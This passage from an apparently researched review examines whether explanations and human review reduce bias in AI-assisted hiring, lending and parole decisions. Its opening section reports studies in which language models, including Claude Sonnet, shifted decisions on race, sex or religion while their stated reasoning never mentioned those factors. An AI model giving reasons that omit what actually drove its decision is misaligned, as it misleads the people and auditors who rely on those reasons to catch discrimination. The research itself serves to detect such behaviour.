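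Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models on hiring decisions, using real résumés with the names changed to signal race or sex. They instructed the models not to discriminate, and in simple tests the bias almost vanished. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

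Karvonen and Marks searched the models' stated reasons for any mention of race or gender, first by keyword and then with another language model, and found none. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never acknowledged race or gender. The models also favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges over those linked to mostly white ones, even without names. Colleges differ in more than race, but the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised signals of race and sex inside models whose workings they could alter. Information about race and sex was therefore affecting decisions, although the stated reasons did not mention it.

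Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions. Their software generates a list of details that might matter, writes pairs of applications that differ in one detail, and tests whether the decisions differ more than chance would explain. It reports a bias only if the model cited the detail in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Even a statement that the detail was irrelevant counts as citing it.

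They tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found unmentioned biases in all of them. The effects ranged from about 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and those involving sex and race favoured women and minorities. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than for otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases in which its decision changed. For one pair of applications with identical finances, it reasoned that the applicant's debts were a decisive problem in one but were outweighed by good credit in the other. Three models favoured loan applicants with proficient English, which could be a proxy for nationality.

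One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, mentioned demographic details much more often than the others. This makes its reasoning more useful to an auditor but does not make its decisions fair. In loan cases it sometimes called such details irrelevant, and Arcuschin and colleagues note that the underlying biases still exist. Training a model to reason at length did not clearly reduce the number of unmentioned biases. On loan decisions, a reasoning model and a related model without that training had the same number.

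*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. Any short account leaves things out, but one that omits the detail that changed the decision fails a recruiter who is checking for discrimination, even if the rest is accurate. The tests above found the bias by changing that detail and running the model again, a comparison that a recruiter reading the reasons for a single rejection does not have.

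### Models that people can read directly

Some researchers therefore prefer models that need no separate explanation. Lundberg and Lee themselves write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For example, anyone who reads the lender's formula can see that it adds 12 points for a women's college, and this description is equally accurate for every applicant. Because the formula is the model, it cannot misrepresent how the model decides, as LIME's approximation or a language model's stated reasons can.

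With a readable formula, a reviewer has a good chance of spotting an obvious proxy, and the lender can remove it and calculate exactly what changes. This is a strong reason to use such a formula when it predicts well enough. The benefit shrinks as the formula grows because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, nobody can follow a prediction that depends on hundreds of inputs. Short formulas are also harder to write for judging free text, such as a CV.

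Even a short formula does not show who attended the college, how often women and men repay, or whether the lender chose the right outcome to predict. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) treats part of a formula as a proxy if it both influences the result and is statistically linked to a protected attribute. That part can combine several inputs, so finding it requires a systematic search using data on the protected attribute, even when every coefficient is visible.

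## Whether people who see explanations decide more fairly

A loan officer may learn from a chart that attending a women's college added 12 points to an applicant's risk score. She could then overrule the score, ignore the chart, or conclude that people from that college are bad at repaying loans. Researchers study these reactions by comparing the decisions people make when given the same recommendations with and without explanations.

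Many experiments have asked participants only how fair the system seems to them. This is a poor substitute for checking their decisions, because opinions about fairness depend on the style of the explanation, the outcome of the decision and how much people know about the system. According to experiments that Schoeffer and colleagues cite, people usually dislike a model that uses sex or race, but may change their minds when told that using them makes the model's error rates more equal.

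### The same advice with different explanations

Schoeffer and colleagues asked 600 online participants to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Recruiters who search the web for candidates face a similar task. Everyone received the same AI recommendations, eight right and six wrong. The researchers chose the six errors to match stereotypes, so the AI recommended "teacher" for three women who were professors and "professor" for three men who were teachers.

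A third of the participants saw no explanation. The rest saw highlighted words from one of two models that made identical recommendations about these 14 people. One model used only words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used only words that indicate a person's sex, including obvious ones such as "husband" and less obvious ones such as "engineering".

Neither kind of explanation helped participants tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Participants classified 59.5% of the biographies correctly without explanations, 56.9% when the explanations showed job-related words and 58.0% when they showed gendered words, and chance could account for the differences. Participants who saw gendered words overrode more recommendations than those who saw job-related words, but the additional recommendations they overrode included both correct and incorrect ones.

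The explanations did change who suffered from the errors. Without them, participants mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of men professors. Explanations that showed gendered words cut this gap from 19.3 to 9.7 percentage points, because participants became more willing to call a woman a professor, whether or not she was one, and mistook more men professors for teachers. Explanations that showed job-related words widened the gap, and participants who saw them were less likely to question a recommendation that a man was a professor, even when he was a teacher.

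Gendered words therefore made the decisions fairer by the standard of equal error rates, although nobody had become better at spotting mistakes. The lender's figures show how this kind of correction can do harm. Suppose an officer learns that the system is too hard on group A and overrides a random three-quarters of its flags in that group. The group's false positive rate falls from 30% to 7.5%, the same as in group B. But she also approves about 260 people who will default, and the reliable borrowers she still refuses are chosen at random. Approving people because of their group may also be unlawful discrimination.

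Participants' opinions of the system were even less informative. They rated its fairness an average of 3.5 on a scale from 1 (unfair) to 5 (fair) when the explanations highlighted job-related words, and 2.5 when they highlighted gendered words, although its recommendations were identical. Participants who thought it least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who thought it fairest, but the ratio of good overrides to bad ones was about the same whatever people thought of its fairness. A company could therefore make reviewers more compliant by highlighting job-related words, without making its system any fairer.

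Real explanations would probably mix the two kinds of words, which the experiment kept apart, and its participants were members of the public rather than recruiters. The size of the effect may differ in practice, but the experiment shows that a smaller gap between groups does not prove that reviewers are catching mistakes.

### Direct bias, proxy bias and disclosure

In the biographies, a word such as "husband" made the use of a person's sex easy to see. Goyal and colleagues tested whether people also notice a proxy. They asked 350 people to predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The loans came from a real lending website, but the researchers invented each applicant's sex and university. They also made repayment less common among women in the data, so that the model would learn to be biased.

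The model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time, a ratio of 0.67. Some participants saw profiles that gave the applicant's sex, which the model used directly. Others saw profiles that gave the applicant's university instead, and the model rated applicants from women's colleges lower. Some participants in each group also saw a chart of how much each input had influenced the prediction.

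After participants had judged ten applications, the researchers told all of them that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. Some of the participants who saw universities also learned which ones were most strongly associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applications. The table shows the statistically significant effects on participants' opinions of the model and on the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates.

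| Comparison | Type of bias | Did people think the model less fair? | Did their decisions become more equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations against no explanations, before disclosure | Sex | Yes | No, less equal |
| | University | No | No, less equal |
| After disclosure against before, without explanations | Sex | No | No change |
| | University | Only if told which colleges were linked to women | No change |
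| After disclosure against before, with explanations | Sex | No further change | No change |
| | University | Yes | Yes |
| Explanations and disclosure against neither | Sex | Yes | No change |
| | University | Yes | No change |

The charts helped people notice direct bias, but not proxy bias. In both cases, people who saw charts accepted fewer women than people who did not. Participants' comments suggest that the charts gave some of them a reason to agree with the model's bias. People without charts relied on their own impressions of a university, while some who saw charts adopted the model's view. One of them wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

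Explanations also increased accuracy, but the researchers had made repayment less common among women, so people who followed the bias scored as more accurate. A real lender whose old records reflected past discrimination could also mistake bias for accuracy when testing its officers.

Disclosing the bias helped people who had seen charts of the university model. They then accepted more women, and their decisions became more equal, though accuracy fell by about one percentage point when they also knew which colleges were linked to women. However, their decisions were not significantly more equal than those of people who had seen neither charts nor disclosures, so disclosure seems mainly to have reversed the harm done by the explanations. This is somewhat uncertain because everyone learned about the bias between the two rounds, so the study cannot separate the effect of disclosure from the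 effect of practice on ten applications.

Some people still trusted the model after learning that it was biased. One wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others wanted to correct the bias but didn't know how. A participant who suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college, but had not seen the list, could not tell from the chart whether the prediction was discriminatory. Some who had seen the list struggled to remember which colleges were on it.

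In every condition, participants' decisions were more equal than the model's recommendations, so human review itself reduced the bias somewhat. Before disclosure, explanations made this review less effective. Goyal and colleagues recommend combining explanations with disclosure to help people notice proxy bias, but they did not find that the combination made decisions fairer.

### When explanations make biased advice more persuasive

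An experiment with money at stake also found that explanations made decisions less equal. Wang, Liang and Yin, in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, analysed the bids of 459 people who acted as travel agents booking rooms in New York. The participants saw real Airbnb listings, including the host's race, and guessed the lowest price the host would accept. They earned more for lower bids, but nothing if they bid below the host's price.

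Some participants worked alone. The others received price predictions from either a model with little racial bias or a highly biased one, with or without an explanation. The explanations used SHAP to colour each detail of the listing according to whether it raised or lowered the predicted price. For the highly biased model, the colours clearly showed that a Black host's race lowered the prediction substantially.

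Seeing this did not lead people to correct it. Across both models, explanations increased the median shortfall in bids to Black hosts from 1.1% to 2.3% of the client's budget. For two nearly identical listings, one with a Black host and one with a white host, the shortfall rose from zero to 3.6%, or about $7 on a $200 budget. The choice of model mattered more, with a median shortfall across all listings of 0.4% for the less biased model and 8.2% for the highly biased one. A company that wanted fairer bids would therefore gain much more from using a less biased model than from removing the explanations.

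Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanations made the bias look like a real pattern in the market. In a sense it was one, because Black hosts in their data charged less than white hosts for similar listings, an average of $135 a night compared with $162, so an agent could profit by offering Black hosts less. Loan officers may face the same temptation if a proxy really does predict default, since they can learn from an explanation that reveals the proxy that using it is profitable.

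The participants then bid on ten more listings without AI, and fairness no longer differed significantly between any of the groups. The biased advice had affected their bids while they were using it, but they did not form a lasting habit, perhaps because they had seen only ten predictions and did not yet know how well their bids had done.

Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, obtained a different result in a hiring experiment. They analysed the choices of 294 people who compared 20 pairs of job candidates without AI, then 20 with it, then 20 without it again. When a pair contained a man and a woman, the AI favoured the same sex every time. Half the groups also saw a counterfactual explanation, for instance that the AI would have recommended the other candidate if her education score had been higher.

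That explanation was false, because the software would have rejected her whatever her score. But the software always cited a quality on which she had scored lower, so a recruiter who checked the explanation against her file would have found nothing wrong. Participants chose the recommended candidate in about 70% of cases, and the explanations did not significantly change this. When Kuhl and Bush later asked what people had noticed about the tool, only eight of the 294 mentioned any systematic bias. The question was optional, so a few others may have noticed it and not said so.

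The explanations did seem to affect people's decisions after the AI was removed. People who had seen only recommendations moved towards the sex that the software favoured, while those who had also seen explanations moved towards the other sex. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked resistance, and point out that this may have replaced one bias with another. The finding comes from 130 participants, and only from pairs of candidates with equal total scores. Wang and colleagues found no lasting effect, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

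### How closely people read explanations

These experiments are based on the assumption that people read the explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) started with the same assumption in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, but dropped it after seeing their results. Their participants predicted whether university students would drop out, so that the university could offer extra support. Each participant made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice.

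The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation did not follow the instruction. The researchers admit that they hid it too well. It also appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everybody's first choice and participants had little reason to read on. Separately from this test, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice before making their final choice in 44.8% of cases.

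Final choices were right 75.1% of the time when participants read for under two seconds and 66.8% when they read for more than 20, perhaps because they spent longer on difficult cases. The AI's advice still raised overall accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%. A quick read may therefore be enough for many ordinary decisions, but it is less likely to reveal that a harmless-looking input is a proxy.

People spent about four times as long on the advice when it came with a written explanation as when it came with none, and about three times as long when it came with a bar chart. They spent only about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice. This is worrying if the reviewer shares the system's bias. A recruiter who already doubts a candidate because of a stereotype will find that the system agrees, and will probably skim the explanation that could have exposed the bias. This is an inference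 from the results, since Spillner and colleagues did not measure bias between groups.

Professionals do not necessarily benefit from explanations, though they may read more carefully than people recruited online. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons examined 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% when they saw its predictions. Adding images that highlighted the areas that led to each prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

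Other types of explanation may work better in medicine. Kuhl and Bush cite a clinical study by Lee and Chew in which counterfactual explanations reduced over-reliance on AI by 21% compared with scores showing each input's importance. Both medical results concern mistakes in general, not differences between groups of patients.

### A favourable result on parole decisions

In the most encouraging experiment, Daish and colleagues showed people a different kind of explanation, a chart of how biased the AI was between ethnic groups and how much each input contributed to the bias. The 48 participants, half of them Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole to people whose criminal histories came from the COMPAS data. The researchers used each history four times, for a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman, so that no group had worse records than another.

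Each participant made decisions without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus the charts, in varying order. The researchers calculated the gap between each person's accuracy on Black and white candidates, ignoring which group did better, and averaged these gaps. The average fell from 26.6 percentage points without AI to 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 when the charts were added, and the researchers concluded that the charts had made people fairer.

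But participants made only eight decisions alone, compared with 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and small samples produce large gaps by luck. With four Black and four white candidates, an unbiased person who has a 60% chance of being right about each one could easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. With 16 candidates in each group, the gap due to luck would usually be smaller. Because the researchers ignored the direction of each gap, averaging over many people does not remove the effect of luck.

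The last row of the table gives the average gap that luck alone would produce if every decision had an independent 60% chance of being right. All the figures except those in this row come from Daish and colleagues.

| | Alone | With AI recommendations | With recommendations and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average accuracy gap by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
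| Average accuracy gap by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Average gap from luck alone (points) | 26.7 | 19.2 | 13.7 |

Chance alone would produce nearly the same pattern. Comparing the second and third conditions tests the effect of the charts. The race gap fell by 5.6 points between them, and chance would have reduced it by 5.5. The gap by sex shrank about as much, although the charts showed only ethnic bias. Daish and colleagues find this puzzling, but it is what one would expect if the number of decisions caused both gaps to shrink.

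The gaps with AI advice are slightly smaller than chance would predict. This may be because the recommendations were right exactly half the time for every group, so anyone who always followed them would have had no gap.

Daish and colleagues anticipated this problem and ran a simulation with synthetic data before the experiment. They found that the differing numbers of decisions had no significant effect. But they report no figures from the simulation, and their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. They could settle this by drawing eight comparable decisions at random from each participant's 16 and 32 and recalculating the gaps. If the charts made people fairer, the gaps should still shrink.

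The same doubt applies to their other main result. Among the candidates participants denied parole, the average share who went on to reoffend rose from 45.3% without AI to 62.8% with the charts. But half of all candidates reoffended and participants were right about 60% of the time, so even without AI, correct denials must have outnumbered wrong ones overall. The average could fall below 50% only because the researchers calculated the share separately for each participant, and some denied parole to very few candidates. This distortion would shrink as the number of decisions grew.

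If the improvement is real, the charts can only have worked by reminding participants to think about bias. The charts' values were random, and the researchers attached high-bias and low-bias charts equally often to right and wrong recommendations, so even a careful reader could not have used them to tell good advice from bad. A one-sentence warning, which the experiment did not test, might have worked as well. It would also have been easier to use, since participants gave the version with charts the lowest usability score of the three.

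The idea behind the charts is still worth testing. A fair test would use a model with a known bias, charts that describe it accurately and the same number of decisions in every condition.

### What the more successful interventions share

Apart from the parole experiment, explanations were followed by more equal decisions in two cases. In one, gendered words in the biographies were highlighted, and in the other, people who had already seen charts of the loan model were told about proxy bias. In both cases, people could see that the system treated women differently and connect this to something in the case in front of them, such as the word "husband" or the name of a college.

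Both the charts and the information about bias seem to matter. People who learned about the loan model's bias and the women's colleges, but saw no charts, thought the model was less fair, but their decisions were no more equal. Goyal and colleagues suggest that they did not know which predictions to overturn. People who saw the charts but had not heard about the bias could identify the input, but tended to accept how the model used it. In the rental experiment, participants followed the advice even though the explanations showed that a Black host's race lowered the price. The researchers had not told them that this was a fault, and the participants had a financial reason to treat it as useful information.

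A lender could apply these findings by showing its officers the false positive rates for groups A and B next to a note that a women's college had raised the applicant's score. Schoeffer and colleagues also propose telling decision-makers directly how fairly a system treats different groups. That information would have to be accurate, because people in their experiment reacted to gendered words whether the advice was right or wrong, and would probably have reacted the same way to a system whose errors affected women and men equally.

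Even accurate disclosure that the system wrongly flags too many people in group A does not tell the officer which of them would repay. In both successful cases, people became more generous to women in general but no better at identifying wrong recommendations. Some of the women they favoured were teachers who were not professors, or applicants who would not repay on time.

The lender must also measure a bias before it can disclose it. If it can change the model, it would usually do better to remove the college from the inputs or adjust the cut-off than to ask each officer to compensate by instinct. Disclosure makes most sense when the lender cannot do this, for example because it rents the model from another company and sees only the scores.

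## Whether reviewers correct biased advice in experiments

A loan officer who reviews a system's advice may reduce its bias, pass it on or add her own. To find out which, researchers compare the decisions people make using the advice to those they make alone and those the system would make alone.

### Risk scores for defendants

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, made an early comparison of this kind. They recruited 554 people online and asked them to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Each participant read 25 short profiles that gave the defendant's age, race, sex, alleged offence and criminal record. Some participants also saw a risk score from a model that did not use race or sex. Participants earned a bonus for accurate estimates.

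People who saw the score made better predictions than people who didn't, but worse ones than the model alone. With 50% as the cut-off for predicting trouble, people who saw the score had a false positive rate of 14.8%, compared with 17.7% for people without it and 10.1% for the model. The relative improvement was about the same for Black and white defendants, but participants who saw the score still had a false positive rate of 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants.

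Green and Chen also measured how far the score moved people. For each defendant, let c be the average estimate of people who did not see the score, t the average estimate of people who did, and r the score itself. The influence of the score is then:

I = (t − c) / (r − c)

The score's average influence on participants was 0.61, where 0 means that they ignored it and 1 means that they adopted it. When the score was lower than participants' own estimates, it influenced them equally for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 25.9% greater for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). Participants also set their estimate above the score in 30% of cases involving Black defendants and 22% of those involving white defendants.

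This happened partly because participants double-counted criminal history. They raised their estimates for people with long records, which the score had already taken into account, and Black defendants had longer records on average. The extra harm was modest, and by one of Green and Chen's calculations the racial difference in how much the score raised people's estimates could have been due to chance. The participants were not judges, either. Still, the experiment gave reason to doubt that a score keeps its statistical properties once people use it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) later also raised the concern that risk scores might lead officials to focus on reducing risk at the expense of other values.

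### Hiring with racially biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave people biased advice, which Green and Chen had not set out to do. The 528 participants in this experiment, all in the United States, chose candidates for 16 occupations, eight with high status, such as nurse practitioner, and eight with low status, such as housekeeper.

On each screen, participants saw a job description and five résumés. Two candidates were white, two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth clearly lacked the qualifications. All were men, and their names and club memberships indicated their race. The researchers wrote the work histories with ChatGPT, asked other people to rate them, and kept the four most similar in quality for each job. Participants had four minutes to read everything and pick three candidates to interview. Anyone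 who left out the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

Each participant did this four times, first without advice and then, in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For the moderate bias, the researchers had three real language models rank résumés and copied the rates at which the models preferred white candidates. They also tested the same bias in reverse.

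The researchers excluded 345 of the 2,300 trials because participants had picked the unqualified candidate, and others because of an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526. The table compares the share of recommendations that favoured white candidates with the estimated share of participants' choices that contained a white majority.

| Advice | High-status jobs: advice favoured white candidates | High-status jobs: people chose a white majority | Low-status jobs: advice favoured white candidates | Low-status jobs: people chose a white majority |
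|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

People showed no significant racial preference when they received no advice or neutral advice. When they received severely biased advice for high-status jobs, they favoured the same group as the AI about 90% of the time, whichever group that was. Applying Green and Chen's measure to the averages in the table gives an influence of about 0.7 to 0.8 for severely biased advice and 0.8 to 1.1 for moderately biased advice.

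Participants therefore corrected a little of the severe bias and almost none of the moderate bias. This is discouraging for human oversight, because the moderate bias was modelled on real systems, and a company is more likely to miss the bias in a moderately biased system than in one that rejects every Black candidate.

Participants had to pick three people, so at least one came from each group, and the 90% figure does not mean that 90% of interviews went to one group. When 90% of choices favour white candidates, each qualified white candidate has about a 95% chance of an interview and each other qualified candidate about 55%, a ratio of 0.58. After moderately biased advice, when 75% of choices favoured white candidates, the ratio is about 0.71. Both ratios are below the four-fifths mark, whereas people working without advice came close to parity for the same jobs.

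### Whether awareness of bias helped

Wilson and colleagues also tested whether making people think about bias would protect them. Participants took an implicit association test, in which they sorted words and pictures by race and social status as fast as they could. Their speed is used to infer which ideas they associate with each other. Some employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias. The test came before the hiring task in half of the experimental conditions and after it in the other half.

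Those who took the test first made about 13% more choices that went against stereotypes, such as favouring Black candidates for high-status jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The result also covers all the trials, including those without AI, so it does not show that the test helped people resist biased advice in particular. The effect was much smaller than that of severely biased advice, which moved people's choices for high-status jobs by about 40 percentage points.

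Participants' scores on the test, stated beliefs about race and hiring experience did not predict their choices. Their opinion of the AI mattered more, but a low opinion did not reliably keep them from following its biased advice. Those who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI severely favoured the other group.

Among people who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severely biased advice changed choices by 4% on average when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may find familiar biases easier to notice. If so, training that covers only familiar stereotypes could leave reviewers unprepared for a system with an unusual bias. This part of the analysis was exploratory and needs a separate test.

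### What equal candidates leave untested

The four serious candidates for each job were about equally qualified, so following the AI's recommendation did not mean choosing a weaker one. A participant with no reason to prefer one résumé over another could reasonably have used the recommendation as a tie-breaker, even though it was biased. Participants might have objected more often if the AI had passed over someone clearly stronger.

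Other features of the experiment may have encouraged participants to follow the AI. They received a fixed fee, so they earned nothing extra for choosing well. They had about a minute for each qualified résumé, a pace the researchers chose to resemble real screening, and nobody told them that the advice might be biased. Wilson and colleagues call for studies of experienced recruiters, who, like those at the Danish job portal Jobindex, have real vacancies to fill.

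These limits matter less for jobs where hundreds of people apply for a few places, because many applicants will be hard to tell apart and a recruiter may often need a tie-breaker. The experiment is good evidence about those close decisions, but weaker evidence about cases where a reviewer has a solid reason to disagree with the advice.

### Bankers and personnel staff with a warning

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Their choices had real consequences for both themselves and the applicants.

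The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier completed two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they decided how much they would repay if a banker lent them 100 points that grew to 300. Personnel staff earned more if they hired someone who had solved many sums, and bankers earned more if they lent to someone who repaid a lot. Applicants earned money from these tasks only if a professional chose them.

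The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI used sex and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI left out sex and nationality. It was fair only in that sense, because inputs such as income could still act as a proxy for sex. The researchers had first tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, but could not get satisfactory results for sex and nationality together.

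Before seeing any applicants, each professional said which characteristics mattered and which type of applicant they preferred. They then chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. One group had no AI, another had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. The AI gave each applicant an overall grade, with plus and minus signs showing how each characteristic affected the grade. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and told people with the fair AI that relying on it would prevent discrimination.

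The professionals had both an explanation and a disclosure of bias, the combination that Goyal and colleagues recommend. They followed the fair AI and the generic one equally, whereas they would have followed the fair one more often if the warning had worked. They followed both only weakly, choosing the applicant with the higher grade only about 55% of the time even when the grades were two levels apart.

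The professionals also rated the two AIs as equally fair, although the researchers had told them how each one worked (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the full report on the experiment). In a smaller experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, cited by Wilson and colleagues, people relied less on biased recommendations when they noticed the bias. Being told about a bias may not have the same effect as noticing it, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

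Ignoring the advice cost the professionals money. Bankers with the generic AI chose applicants who repaid 109.8 points on average. They would have received 119.8 by following its advice. Personnel staff with the generic AI chose people who had solved 59.9 sums on average, while those it recommended had solved 64.8. At the experiment's exchange rate, these differences were worth about 43 and 84 cents. The researchers had no separate test data, so the AI might have done worse with new applicants.

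### How the final decisions changed

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led people to choose fewer Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

The full report describes the change in favour of men more narrowly. It says the generic AI reduced the existing bias against men on average across all the professionals, and it finds the new bias against women among male professionals. The shift towards men is therefore clearer than the claim that the group as a whole ended up discriminating against women. In the same breakdown, Germans who used the fair AI remained biased against Italians, although the AI ignored nationality.

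Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether even a fair AI could help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. For example, a manager might hire a man unless the woman seems at least two points better. The woman's true quality is 7 and the man's is 6. Working alone, the manager misjudges them as 8 and 5 and hires the woman. An AI that rated both correctly would remove the error that helped her, and the manager would hire the man.

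The experiment did not support this worry. People who said they preferred women or Italians chose more of them. The AI shifted choices on average, but these preferences had about the same effect with the fair AI, with the generic AI and without any AI.

### Company interests and fairness

After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, then held workshops with seven of them. The interviewees distinguished between their own biases, those of their organisation and those of society, but generally saw their job as representing their employer. They were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. One asked whose perspective the decision should take and said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

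Some participants said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted company strategy. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system and feedback on whether their decisions had been right, which the experiment had not given them.

Interviews with thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these views are, and what people say in an interview may differ from what they do. In the experiment, the professionals gave up money by ignoring the AI, so a concern for profit does not explain their choices there. But the interviews suggest that an officer may recognise a bias and still put the bank's profits first, which a better explanation would not solve. Such an officer lacks what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the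 impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the Commission unit behind the study, calls for organisations to change their culture and training as well as their software.

### Why one group deferred and the other resisted

Wilson's participants copied biased advice closely, while the professionals in Italy and Germany mostly disregarded the AI's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The professionals disregarded the fair AI as often as the generic one, which suggests that they weren't refusing the generic AI's advice because they objected to discrimination.

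One explanation for the different results is selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits one's own views. Gaudeul and colleagues cite Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), who studied it in public-sector decisions, and Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, who found that police officers followed recommendations that matched their professional judgement. On this account, Wilson's participants had little reason to resist the advice because they had no strong preferences among the candidates, whereas the professionals had just written down their preferences.

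The evidence for selective adherence in these experiments is mixed, however. Researchers must show that advice changes people's decisions more when it fits their preferences, because even a loan officer who never looks at the system's advice will agree with it when it matches her own choice. Gaudeul and colleagues say that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences, but those preferences had about the same effect without any AI. Better evidence is that the generic AI affected men more than women, and that Green and Chen's scores influenced people more when the scores raised the estimated risk of Black defendants.

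Wilson's results point the other way. Participants followed advice that contradicted racial stereotypes about as closely as advice that matched them, and their own associations and beliefs did not predict their choices. Selective adherence may matter most when people have definite views about the case, but it doesn't explain everything. The two experiments also differed in task and incentive:

| | Wilson and colleagues | Gaudeul and colleagues |
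|---|---|---|
| Serious candidates | About equally qualified | Differed in age, education, income or interview score |
| People's own criteria | Not stated beforehand | Stated before they saw any applicants |
| Form of advice | Recommended or not | Grades, with a plus or minus for each characteristic |
| Warning about bias | None | Yes, for the generic AI |
| Pay | Fixed fee | Depended partly on the applicants chosen |
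| Influence of advice (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | About 0.7 to 1.1 | About 0.1 |

The last row applies Green and Chen's measure to both experiments. The value for the professionals is based on the assumption that, without AI, they would have chosen the higher-graded applicant half the time.

The differences between the applicants probably explain much of the gap. The professionals could choose by education or income without help, while Wilson's participants had little besides the AI's recommendation to distinguish the candidates. The AI's advice was profitable, so pay should have encouraged the professionals to follow it, but without feedback they could not learn that it was profitable. Performance pay had a different effect in the Airbnb experiment by Wang and colleagues, where participants could profit from the bias that the explanations revealed.

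This explanation is still an inference, because neither team varied these conditions one at a time. To test it directly, researchers could give the same reviewers the same biased advice about two sets of candidates, one evenly matched and one with clear differences. They could also pay some reviewers a fixed fee and others by results.

### When the reviewer and the system are both biased

Green and Chen's formula also helps explain why resistance did not make the professionals' decisions fair. Rearranged, it becomes:

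t = (1 − I) × c + I × r

People's final decisions are roughly a mixture of what they would have decided alone and what the system recommends. Any gap between groups in those decisions is likewise a mixture of their own gap and the system's, and the more closely they follow the advice, the closer it is to the system's.

Suppose a bank's officers, deciding without the system, favour women over men by four percentage points and Germans over Italians by four. The system favours men by 40 points and Germans by 20, and its influence on the officers' decisions is 0.1. When the officers use the system, the gap between women and men nearly disappears (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 40 = −0.4 points), but the gap between Germans and Italians grows from four points to 5.6 (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20).

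These figures are invented, but their pattern resembles the averages in the Commission's full report. The専professionals and the generic AI had opposite biases by sex, which partly cancelled out, but similar biases by nationality, which added up. A bank that checked only how its officers treated women and men could mistake the partial cancellation for successful oversight, even though nobody had identified and corrected a biased recommendation.

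## What happened when people oversaw real systems

Outside of experiments, organisations rarely know what the system alone, the staff alone and the two together would have decided in the same cases. Most field studies of oversight therefore allow fewer comparisons than experiments do.

### Recruiters who could not see names

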